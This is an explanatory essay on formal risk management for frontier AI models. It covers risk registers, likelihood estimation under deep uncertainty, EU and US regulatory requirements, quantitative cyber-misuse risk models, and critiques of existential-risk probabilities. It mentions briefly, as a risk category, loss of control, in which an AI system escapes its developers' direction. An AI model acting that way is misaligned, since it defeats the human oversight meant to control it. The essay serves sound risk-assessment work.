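# Formal Risk Management under Deep Uncertainty about AI Risks

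## Formal risk management and deep uncertainty

Formal risk management is a documented, repeated process in which an organisation identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and impact, judges whether they are acceptable, and reduces the ones that are not. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have practised versions of it for decades, and governments have begun to ask the same of companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Organisations record their risks in a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk a description, ratings, an owner, the measures taken and a review date. One entry in an AI developer's register might look like the table below. The firm and its figures are imaginary, and the scenario follows one sketched in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

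| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Within the next 12 months, criminals use the model to collect staff email addresses, write malware and draft phishing messages, and hold the data of small and medium-sized firms to ransom |
| Likelihood | 3 of 5, "possible" (10–30%) |
| Impact | 4 of 5, "major" ($10–100 million in total losses) |
| Owner | Head of misuse prevention |
| Measures | Training the model to refuse; filters on inputs and outputs; monitoring and banning of accounts |
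| Review date | 1 March 2027, or before the next model release if that comes sooner |

The owner and the measures are easy to fill in, but the likelihood is harder. To put it between 10% and 30%, someone at the firm has to estimate how many criminal groups would try, how many would pick this model over a rival's, how often the refusals and filters would fail, and how well the victims defend themselves. The firm can draw on test results on the model's hacking skill, perhaps a log of banned accounts, and public records of past attacks, but it has to rely on judgement for the rest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

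### The risk management cycle

The general template for the process is ISO 31000, an International Organization for Standardization standard for any organisation and any kind of risk. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), offers guidelines, and firms cannot be certified for following them. A revision was at the committee-draft stage in January 2026.

At the start of the cycle, the organisation sets the scope and criteria. It decides which activities and period to assess, how much risk to accept, and how to measure likelihood and consequence. In older safety-critical industries, the criteria are often numerical. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers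 mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards. For the ransomware entry, a criterion of the aviation type might be "no more than a 5% chance a year of losses above $10 million". A capability threshold might be "the model cannot break into a simulated company network unaided", which does not specify a likelihood.

The next step is identification, which means finding and describing what could go wrong. Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviewed identification techniques that other industries already use. In the fishbone method, for instance, a team starts from a harm and works backwards, repeatedly asking how it might occur. The resulting list of risks goes into the register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also record the assumptions behind the list, the method that produced it, and what changed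 between versions.

The team produces the ratings during the analysis stage. It considers the likelihood of each event, the size of the consequences, how well existing safeguards work, and how confident it is in these judgments. The ISO standard allows qualitative methods, quantitative methods or a mixture. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, and calls this an issue when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining several techniques in such cases. It also says analysts should document their assumptions and differences of opinion and pass them on to decision-makers.

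In the evaluation stage, the organisation compares the results with the criteria it set at the start. It may then do nothing further, keep its existing safeguards, look for new ones, order more analysis or reconsider its objectives. In the treatment stage, it can drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or consequences, share the risk through insurance or contracts, or knowingly keep it. It then reviews whether the treatment worked and whether the facts have changed. The stages often overlap and repeat, and a team can return to the first stage after a good review.

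### What a likelihood rating means

Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two American analysts of nuclear risk, gave a definition in 1981 that engineers still use. A risk is the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Formally it is a set of triplets (s, p, x), one for each scenario s with its probability p and its harm x. Multiplying probability by harm for each scenario and adding up the results gives the expected loss:

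E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

If the ransomware entry is treated as a single scenario, its expected loss is between $1 million (10% of $10 million) and $30 million (30% of $100 million). Expected loss puts different kinds of risk on one scale, but Kaplan and Garrick warned against treating it as a complete measure of risk. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $10 million have the same expected loss, but few firms would consider them equivalent.

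The formula also doesn't specify how to obtain p. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker knows from experience what share of the bottles will burst and can book the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations with no class of similar cases to count, such as the prospects of a new kind of business. The ransomware entry falls between the two. Insurers can use claims to estimate a rate for ransomware attacks in general, but nobody has a long record of attacks that depended on a model released last month.

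Uncertainty also differs by source. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of a well-understood process, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more evidence can reduce it. Suppose that 4% of employees click on a typical phishing link. If 1,000 employees act independently, the number who click will usually be within a dozen or so of 40, and that variation is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether messages written by the model would raise the rate to 6% or to 20% is epistemic, because an experiment could reduce it. A rating of "10–30%" blends both kinds, so a reader of the register cannot tell how much the rating might change with better evidence.

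Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the system works, the probability distributions for the key quantities in those models, and how to value the outcomes. This definition is broader than Knight's distinction, which depends on whether anyone can measure a probability, because it also covers disagreement between the parties and includes values as well as facts.

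AI gives examples of all three. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which formal structure suits which class of AI risk, and two teams that model the same scenario with different structures will struggle to compare their results. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. Harms such as discrimination are hard to value on the same scale as financial losses. The uncertainty is deeper for some risks than for others. Past attacks provide a starting point for estimating ransomware risk, but Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the direction of its developers or users.

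### Why estimates for AI are weakly grounded

Nuclear engineering shows what a better-grounded estimate requires. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller equipment and operator failures, gave each a probability, and combined them through logical diagrams. The method assumes that engineers can specify most of the ways to fail in advance. That is reasonable for a plant with known parts and a single purpose, but people use general-purpose AI models for tasks that the developers never considered, and the models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. Kaplan and Garrick proposed a catch-all scenario for whatever the analysts had not thought of, but a technology this young offers little operating experience from which to set that scenario's probability. Incident databases help only in part, because many rely on voluntary reports and so may over-represent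 events that drew public attention.

Estimates also become outdated quickly. Evaluators may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later have, and it can then do more in use than it did in testing. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, rather than the absolute level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that this baseline varies and may be human performance, the firm's previous model or a competitor's model. A moving baseline can hide a rise in risk. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every assessment will show a small increase, but the total risk will have grown to about 2.6 times its original level.

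Harm from AI usually depends on what people do, and people, unlike mechanical parts, adapt to safety measures. A criminal refused by one model may try another, while defenders may use the same technology to find and fix their weak points. Last year's attack rate is therefore a poor guide to next year's. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, it also gets harder to observe what they would have managed without it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that estimates of uplift, the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system, may eventually be possible only through experiments with recruited participants.

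Developers have many benchmark scores, which measure capability. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre argues that evaluations of systemic risk must go beyond capability assessments, and both reviews of open problems agree. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can perform certain steps of an attack. How often people will use it in attacks, and how much damage they will do, depends on the attackers and their targets.

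An analyst needs a risk model to turn a benchmark score into a probability. A risk model is a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate attached to each step. In one current method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues introduced in 2025, experts look at benchmark results and judge how much an AI model with those scores would raise the success rate at each step of an attack. The translation into risk is therefore still expert opinion, even though the benchmark itself is fairly objective. The result also depends on how the steps are correlated. If an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, its chance of success is about 3% if the steps are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Checking that assumption is laborious, since five parameters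 have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five.

Researchers who have compiled these difficulties draw different lessons from them. Jackson and colleagues want more quantitative modelling. They argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because the work exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps at which an attack is easiest to stop. Ziosi and colleagues are more reserved. They warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. They propose no solutions, but they reviewed the literature stage by stage and sorted each open problem by whether it reflects a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or weak implementation of things already agreed. How to make risk models comprehensive falls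 under lack of consensus, and how to present estimates without hiding the uncertainty falls under poor fit. If that sorting is right, developers cannot solve either problem just by applying existing methods more diligently.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act already obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, signatories must model each systemic risk and estimate "the probability and severity of harm", using methods that are at least state of the art. The Code does not define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what it is. The estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. For example, a signatory could give a percentage range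 for probability and a range in euros for severity, or simply state "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

The decision to release a model also does not have to depend on the probability. Signatories define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must take their analysis into account and leave a safety margin for factors such as tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that users defeat. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

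California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results. These provisions do not prescribe a method for estimating risk. The law also forbids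 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, which may give cautious legal departments some reason to describe risks in words rather than numbers.

New York's law is now close to California's. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the required "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework" (California's term) that must describe how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

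A developer can therefore satisfy the European code by describing likelihood in words instead of numbers, and the American statutes largely let the firm choose the form of its estimate. Firms must still judge what to record as the likelihood when evidence is thin, and there are four competing positions on this. Advocates of numerical estimates would give a probability anyway, because any decision to release or delay a model implies a view of the odds, and others can check and correct that view if it is stated. Their critics would refuse to give a probability that lacks evidence, because a number makes a guess look more reliable than it is. Analysts who use evidence theory would record ignorance separately from chance, with one figure for the weight of evidence that an event will happen and another equal to one minus the weight of evidence that it will not. Planners in the tradition of Lempert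 and his colleagues would spend less effort on estimating which future is most likely and choose measures that work tolerably well across many futures.

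## The case for numerical estimates

An AI developer has to decide whether to release a model and whether to pay for safeguards, even if it cannot estimate the odds of harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion. If the firm cares only about expected cost, it should buy the safeguard whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 1%, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. A firm that declines is acting as though the chance were lower than that. If it writes "likelihood: unknown" in its risk register, its decision still depends on this judgement, but colleagues and regulators will find the judgement harder to see and dispute.

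The firm's choice shows only whether it thinks the chance is above or below 1%, which is less than the argument's advocates sometimes suggest. If the firm could not survive a billion-dollar loss, the choice does not show even that, because the firm might sensibly pay $10 million to remove a 0.3% chance of one. The firm therefore needs only the break-even figure and a view on whether the chance is above or below it, which is usually easier to judge than a precise figure such as "2.6%" for a risk register.

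Numbers also show where people disagree. Two analysts may both rate a type of attack "high" but mean very different things. Suppose they both expect 200 attackers to make six attempts each in a year, at $1 million per success, but one puts the success rate at 3% and the other at 8%. Their totals are $36 million and $96 million, and the whole gap comes from the success rate, which they can then investigate. This is a large part of the case for quantification in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

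They also argue that people can check numerical estimates later. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from a type of attack by ten, and the yearly damage barely changes, its builders know they have to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Forecasters ask for percentages for the same reason. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, could not have scored entrants who answered "a serious possibility".

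Developers' own rules show how imprecise verbal thresholds can be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels of hacking ability at which developers promise extra safeguards. Microsoft's framework referred to "meaningful uplift", Amazon's to "material uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift", and the frameworks generally attached no probabilities to these terms. A few contained figures. Magic, a coding start-up, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what certain attacks would cost a malicious expert. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped that measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

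### When an assessment is worth its cost

A probability estimate takes time and money, so a firm should ask how much a better estimate would be worth. Douglas Hubbard, an American management consultant, built much of *How to Measure Anything* (2007) around this question. He counts any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement, and he advises managers to work out what information is worth before paying for it.

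In the earlier example of the $10 million safeguard, the firm's experts are split between two estimates of the chance of the loss, 0.2% and 5%, and the firm considers them equally likely to be right.

| True chance of the loss | Expected loss without the safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 million | $10 million | Go without |
| 5% | $50 million | $10 million | Buy |

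The average of the two chances is 2.6%, which gives an expected loss of $26 million, so the firm should buy the $10 million safeguard if it has to decide now. If it could learn the true figure first, it would still buy the safeguard at 5%, but at 0.2% it would go without and face an expected loss of $2 million. Its average cost would then be $6 million (half of $10 million plus half of $2 million). Learning the true figure is therefore worth $4 million.

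In general, let C be the cost of the safeguard, L the loss it prevents and p the chance of that loss. The firm does not know p, but it has an average value for it, p̄. Then

value of learning p = min(C, p̄L) − average of min(C, pL)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, and the firm takes the average over the values that p might have. In the example this is $10 million minus $6 million.

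Now suppose the experts are split between 2% and 8%. They still disagree by a factor of four, but both figures are above 1%, so the firm will buy the safeguard whoever is right. Learning the true figure is worth nothing, and the same holds if both figures are below 1%. However much the experts disagree, an assessment is worthwhile only if a plausible result would change the decision and the average saving from such changes is greater than the cost of the assessment, including any delay.

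The $4 million is also a ceiling, because it assumes that the assessment is always right. Suppose an evaluation correctly identifies the chance as "low" or "high" 80% of the time. After a "low" result, there is still a 20% chance that the true figure is 5%, so the average is 1.16%. The firm should buy the safeguard anyway, which makes the evaluation worthless. With 90% accuracy, the average after a "low" result falls to 0.68%, the firm can skip the safeguard, and the evaluation is worth $1.6 million. The evaluation has value only if its accuracy exceeds five in six, or about 83%. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills. If nine experts charged $20,000 each, the $180,000 bill would be worth paying at 90% accuracy but not at 80%.

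The firm had no more evidence for the equal odds than for the estimates themselves, but in this example the odds hardly affect the decision to buy. Buying is the cheaper choice as long as the firm gives the 5% figure a weight of more than one in six, so the firm needs only to reject the view that the pessimistic experts are very probably wrong. The value of further research depends more on the odds. It is $4 million at equal odds, but would be only $800,000 if the firm were 90% sure of the 5% figure.

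Murray and colleagues would similarly direct research toward the input whose uncertainty most raises the top of the estimated range, or toward the expert disagreement that most affects the total. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it measures the effect on the estimate rather than on the decision. An input can account for most of the uncertainty in a loss estimate and still not be worth studying if every plausible value leads to the same choice.

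### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues propose six steps for getting from benchmark scores to an estimate of harm. An invented case shows how they work.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe each one by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Their example lists for cybercrime give 560 combinations, too many to model, so they drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, and favour those with a historical record. In the invented scenario, criminals of modest skill get into the email accounts of small firms and redirect invoice payments.

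In the second step, the analysts break the scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. For deliberate misuse, these are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss. The analysts usually split the chance of success further, by stage of the attack. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show where an attack tends to fail. But a detailed model will miss some unlisted routes that an expert judging the whole attack can allow for. Experts may also picture different methods at each stage, so their combined answers may not describe any real attack.

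The third step is to estimate a baseline for a world without AI from past rates, case studies and expert review. In the invented example, 200 attackers make five attempts each, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and a loss of $20 million a year. To see whether expert review catches errors at this stage, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. A test with one reviewer cannot show much about how often such errors would get through.

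In the fourth step, the analysts choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues would in principle use several kinds of evidence, including experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. They settle for benchmarks because such experiments are expensive and soon out of date. They look for benchmarks that current models have not yet mastered and that contain realistic tasks the analysts can rank by difficulty.

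The fifth step links the indicators to the risk model. The analysts ask experts what value each quantity would take if a certain task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve, and repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose the experts in the invented case decide that a model at the third level would raise attempts from five to six per attacker and the success rate from 2% to 3%. That would give 1,200 attempts and 36 successes, for an expected loss of $36 million. More attempts alone would have raised the loss to $24 million, and a higher success rate alone to $30 million. Those separate increases add up to $14 million, but the combined increase is $16 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

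In the last step, the analysts replace single figures with ranges and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose the experts think 3% is the most likely success rate with AI but would not rule out anything from 1% to 9%. Murray and colleagues fit a smooth curve to such estimates. For quantities without a natural upper limit, they use a curve whose average is one-sixth of the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value. With the other inputs held fixed, the results are as follows.

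| Result | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| Using the most likely success rate | $36 million |
| Average over the whole range | $44 million |
| Range that contains 90% of the draws | $19 million to $75 million |

The average exceeds $36 million because the success rate has more room to rise than to fall. Unlike a single figure, the simulation also gives the probability that the expected loss is above or below a given amount. There is about a 19% chance that it is above $60 million, which would matter to a regulator with that limit, and about a 6% chance that it is no higher than the $20 million baseline. With one uncertain input, an analyst could calculate all this by hand, but ten inputs would require a computer.

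These ranges describe uncertainty about the average year, but not random variation from year to year. If the true success rate were 3%, chance alone would usually produce between 24 and 48 successes, so actual losses would vary more widely than the table suggests. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that experts who think about the average case will probably underestimate total damage if a few attacks cause enormous damage, and recommend modelling such extremes separately.

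### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

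Their most detailed published example is ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. For the baseline, they assumed that ten criminal groups each attack 200 firms a year. An attack must get through nine uncertain stages, with most likely success rates from 50% for executing malicious code to 90% for collecting the victim's data. Multiplying the nine rates gives an overall success rate of 6.4%. Each successful attack costs about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery rather than ransom. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

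Because the model is numerical, its builders could test it against facts they had not used to construct it. The model's figures work out to about $2.1 million a year in ransom for each group, or $210,000 per member before costs, which the builders judged believable. At the same income per head, all the criminals thought to be in the business would collect about $600 million a year worldwide, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The builders could not have made either comparison with a rating of "high". The agreement is only rough support, however, because errors in the number of groups and in their success rate could cancel out.

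With AI at the level of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in email fraud by amateurs. Estimated losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. There was no consistent sign that AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. If that is right, a safeguard aimed only at novices would miss a good deal of the risk.

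Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The stated reason was that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall is partly an artefact of how the researchers estimated the effect of AI. They used human experts only for the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and had a language model stand in for experts in the rest. The model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the attack hasn't changed. Where the researchers had both sets of answers, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

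The simulated results for ransomware against smaller firms show how wide the uncertainty is. They come from the language model's estimates.

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in the first row is not comparable to the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of single figures and the table summarises a lopsided distribution. The range within the first row is more informative, since its top is about 200 times its bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest that comparisons and directions of change are more reliable. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the first row no longer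 describes the best available models.

To save the experts' time, they did not ask how AI would change any stage that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. This simplification is harmless for a single stage, since making that stage certain to succeed would raise the overall success rate by at most 18%. But it may matter for the ransomware model, which has four such stages. If AI made all of them certain to succeed, the overall rate would rise by 71%.

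### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a different way to use numbers. They would calculate the probability that an AI model has crossed a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit, using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but theirs follows one kind of attack from start to finish, while the one Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose covers the wider system, including defences and the availability of hacking tools.

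Phishing is their main example. They cite a 2024 experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote the emails, and 54% of recipients clicked, about as many as for human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts give a new model a 30% chance of writing at expert level. The expected click rate is then 30% of 54 plus 70% of 12, or about 25%. The model now passes a test that an expert-level writer would pass 90% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises to

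0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

and the expected click rate rises to about 40%. In a full network the same test result would also change the estimates for every variable further along the arrows, such as stolen passwords and financial losses. This is the main attraction of the approach, because a developer gets new test results every few weeks and would not have to convene the experts each time.

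The network can also combine opinion with data transparently. Jackson and colleagues would treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts a success rate at 30%, with confidence worth ten cases, and 20 of the next 40 real attempts succeed. The combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%. If the expert's confidence had been worth 200 cases, the estimate would have risen only to 33%. The calculation shows how much an expert's overconfidence can limit the effect of new evidence.

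Their paper presents a design rather than a working model. It breaks phishing down into variables and identifies the evidence that could inform each one, but does not offer a definitive threshold. The participants' later workshop paper, a review of open problems by Jackson and colleagues, describes the approach's technical limits. The arrows cannot form loops, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The tables also grow very quickly. A variable with five causes, each with three states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 243 combinations, most of which will have no data.

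### Objections from the modellers

The most detailed objections to both methods come from people who support quantification. The review came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Developers of each method helped write it, so the weaknesses they admit are more credible than their optimism.

They first object to the assumption, common in current risk models, that inputs are independent. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The cyber study partly accounts for this dependence, because its estimate of each stage's chance of success assumes that the previous stage succeeded and that the AI has a given level of skill. But it does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

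A variation on the invented case shows the effect of that omission. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 100 or 300, each attacker makes six attempts, and the success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 4%. If the number of attackers and the success rate are independent, the average loss is $36 million and the chance of the worst result, $72 million, is one in four. If they rise and fall together, the average is $42 million and the chance of the worst result is one in two. The dependence raises the average modestly but doubles the chance of the worst result, which is the figure a cautious regulator would look at.

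Estimating all 45 correlations among ten inputs is an unattractive remedy. Jackson and colleagues point out that each correlation is another uncertain number, and that adding them can make the result less reliable. A Bayesian network offers an approximation that takes less work. If the analysts add a single variable for the AI model's general skill and let it influence all ten inputs, they need ten links instead of 45 correlations. This captures the most obvious reason for the inputs to move together but ignores the others.

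The second objection is that forecasts of AI catastrophes are hard to validate. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have never happened, and a firm cannot wait for one to test its forecast. The claim that people can check numbers later therefore holds much better for common crimes than for rare disasters. Even forecasts about common crimes are hard to test, because cause and effect are hard to separate. One of the SaferAI models predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice. If the rise comes, however, AI models, defences and police activity will all have changed, so it will be hard to tell what caused it.

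The workshop participants suggested testing risk models in parts. Researchers could give novices access to an AI model, measure how often they complete one stage of an attack, and compare the result with the figure in the risk model. Analysts could also build several risk models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but the same ranking of two safeguards, and that may be enough for someone with a limited budget. Matching rankings are reassuring only if the models differ in substance, because models that rely on the same two benchmarks and the same small circle of experts could share a mistake.

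Third, the baselines are becoming less reliable as criminals use AI routinely. The cyber study drew much of its baseline from statistics two or three years old, and cybercrime changes quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. In one survey the study used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year. Suppose that losses without AI in the invented case have risen from $20 million to $30 million, and that actual losses are $36 million. AI has then multiplied losses by 1.2, rather than the 1.8 implied by the old baseline.

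How much this matters depends on the decision. A firm that releases a model because it adds little to existing risk needs to know the baseline. A government deciding whether to pay for better email security needs to know the total, $36 million, and how much of it the new defences would prevent, but not the baseline.

Workshop participants were also concerned that no set of scenarios covers everything that could go wrong, so many current risk models may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can justify action if it is above the acceptable limit, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe. Estimates for individual scenarios can also be too high. The cyber study, for example, assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their methods in response.

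Supporters reply that building a risk model helps even before anyone adds numbers. In the ransomware example, the researchers tried to match each stage of the attack to a benchmark and found no good match for moving through a victim's network or for negotiating a ransom. For the negotiations they fell back on Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attackers can encrypt the data. Those gaps can help people decide which tests to develop next, even without probabilities. A diagram of the whole attack can also show that two abilities, each harmless by itself, are dangerous in combination.

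This is a good defence of risk models, but a qualitative diagram would deliver the same benefits. Numbers are worth adding only if they help settle decisions, which even very uncertain ones sometimes can. The simulated ransomware losses for October 2025 range from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. If that range is right, a measure that cost $2 million a year and halved the losses would save more than it cost even at the low end. If the measure cost $200 million a year, it would still save far more than it cost at the high end, but it would lose money at the most likely figure. The choice would then depend on how much weight to give the upper part of the range, where the estimates have the least evidence behind them.

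## The case against probabilities without evidence

Some critics would not weigh the upper part of such a range at all, because a probability that nobody can support gives no reason to spend money or restrict anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a detailed argument of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). By existential risk they mean the chance that AI causes human extinction. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to one-off events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection is to governments that justify policy with these particular figures. The argument runs as follows:

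1. A government that imposes costly restrictions must be able to explain its reasons to the people who bear the cost.
2. A probability supplies such a reason only if it rests on past frequencies, on a reliable model of the process, or on the judgement of forecasters with proven skill at that kind of question.
3. Estimates of extinction risk from AI have none of these.
4. Governments should therefore not use them to justify costly restrictions.

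### Frequencies, models and judgement

Past frequencies work best when there are many similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a reference class, a group of comparable drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative, because the main unknowns are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans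 and whether people would lose control of it.

A good model can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but that assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimates do not bear on loss of control.

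Without frequencies or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave figures at least 100 times lower. This gap remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative modelling.

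### Skill at predicting rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another, so a good track record may not justify an estimate that the forecaster cannot explain. Few people would believe a forecaster with a good record on elections who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that no one could score them after the event. The tournament's organisers partly avoided this problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method that had worked well for questions about Covid-19 policy. But participants in a future tournament could score well by staying close to the published medians, and the estimates might converge without any new evidence.

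Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. The first forecaster is better, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly, while luck on the other questions affects both their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

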